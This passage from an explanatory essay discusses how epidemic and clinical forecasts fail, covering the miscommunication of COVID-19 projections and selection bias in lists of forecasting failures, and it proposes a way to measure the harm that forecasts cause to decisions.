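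Poor communication affected mechanistic projections most, probably because people use mechanistic models for what-if questions. In May 2020, newspapers obtained an internal US government document that projected about 3,000 COVID-19 deaths a day by 1 June, but the actual figure was around 1,000. KFF Health News' *Internal Trump Administration Model Projects Deaths Nearly Doubling As States Relax Restrictions* quotes a statement that the preliminary results "are not forecasts", but by then newspapers had already reported the number. A simple safeguard is to state the condition a projection depends on in the same sentence as the number, and to show a second scenario beside it, as Meltzer and colleagues did in their paper.

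### How far failures can carry the argument

These cases are famous because the forecasts failed, so they can't show which kind of model fails more often. That would require knowing how often each kind was used and how often it failed, and nobody has those totals. Suppose agencies used black-box forecasts for 1,000 decisions, 20 of which went badly wrong, and mechanistic projections for 100, five of which went badly wrong. A list of failures would contain four times as many black-box forecasts as mechanistic ones, even though the black-box forecasts failed 2% of the time and the mechanistic ones 5%.

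The list is also skewed toward errors that received publicity. Television audiences saw the projection of 4,000 deaths a day, but a hospital whose software misses a sepsis case may never learn of the mistake. Forecasts also attract less attention when they err in a harmless direction or when officials sensibly ignore them.

A flawed projection can even contribute to a good decision. In March 2020, a chart shown at the White House projected up to 2.2 million US deaths if the country did nothing. According to KFF Health News' *Trump Warns That ‘Hard Days Lie Ahead’*, the chart prompted Trump to drop his plan to reopen the economy by Easter (12 April). Few epidemiologists would say that reopening then would have been wiser. Nobody can check the 2.2 million figure, because the country did act.

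Systematic studies, such as the pooled analysis of Epic's models, have measured how accurate forecasts were, but there seems to be no comparable study of how much harm forecasts caused. To produce one, agencies would have to record, at the time of each important decision, which forecast they used, what they would have done without it, and how much they expected to lose if the forecast was wrong. After several winters, researchers could count the decisions that each kind of model had improved and those it had made worse.
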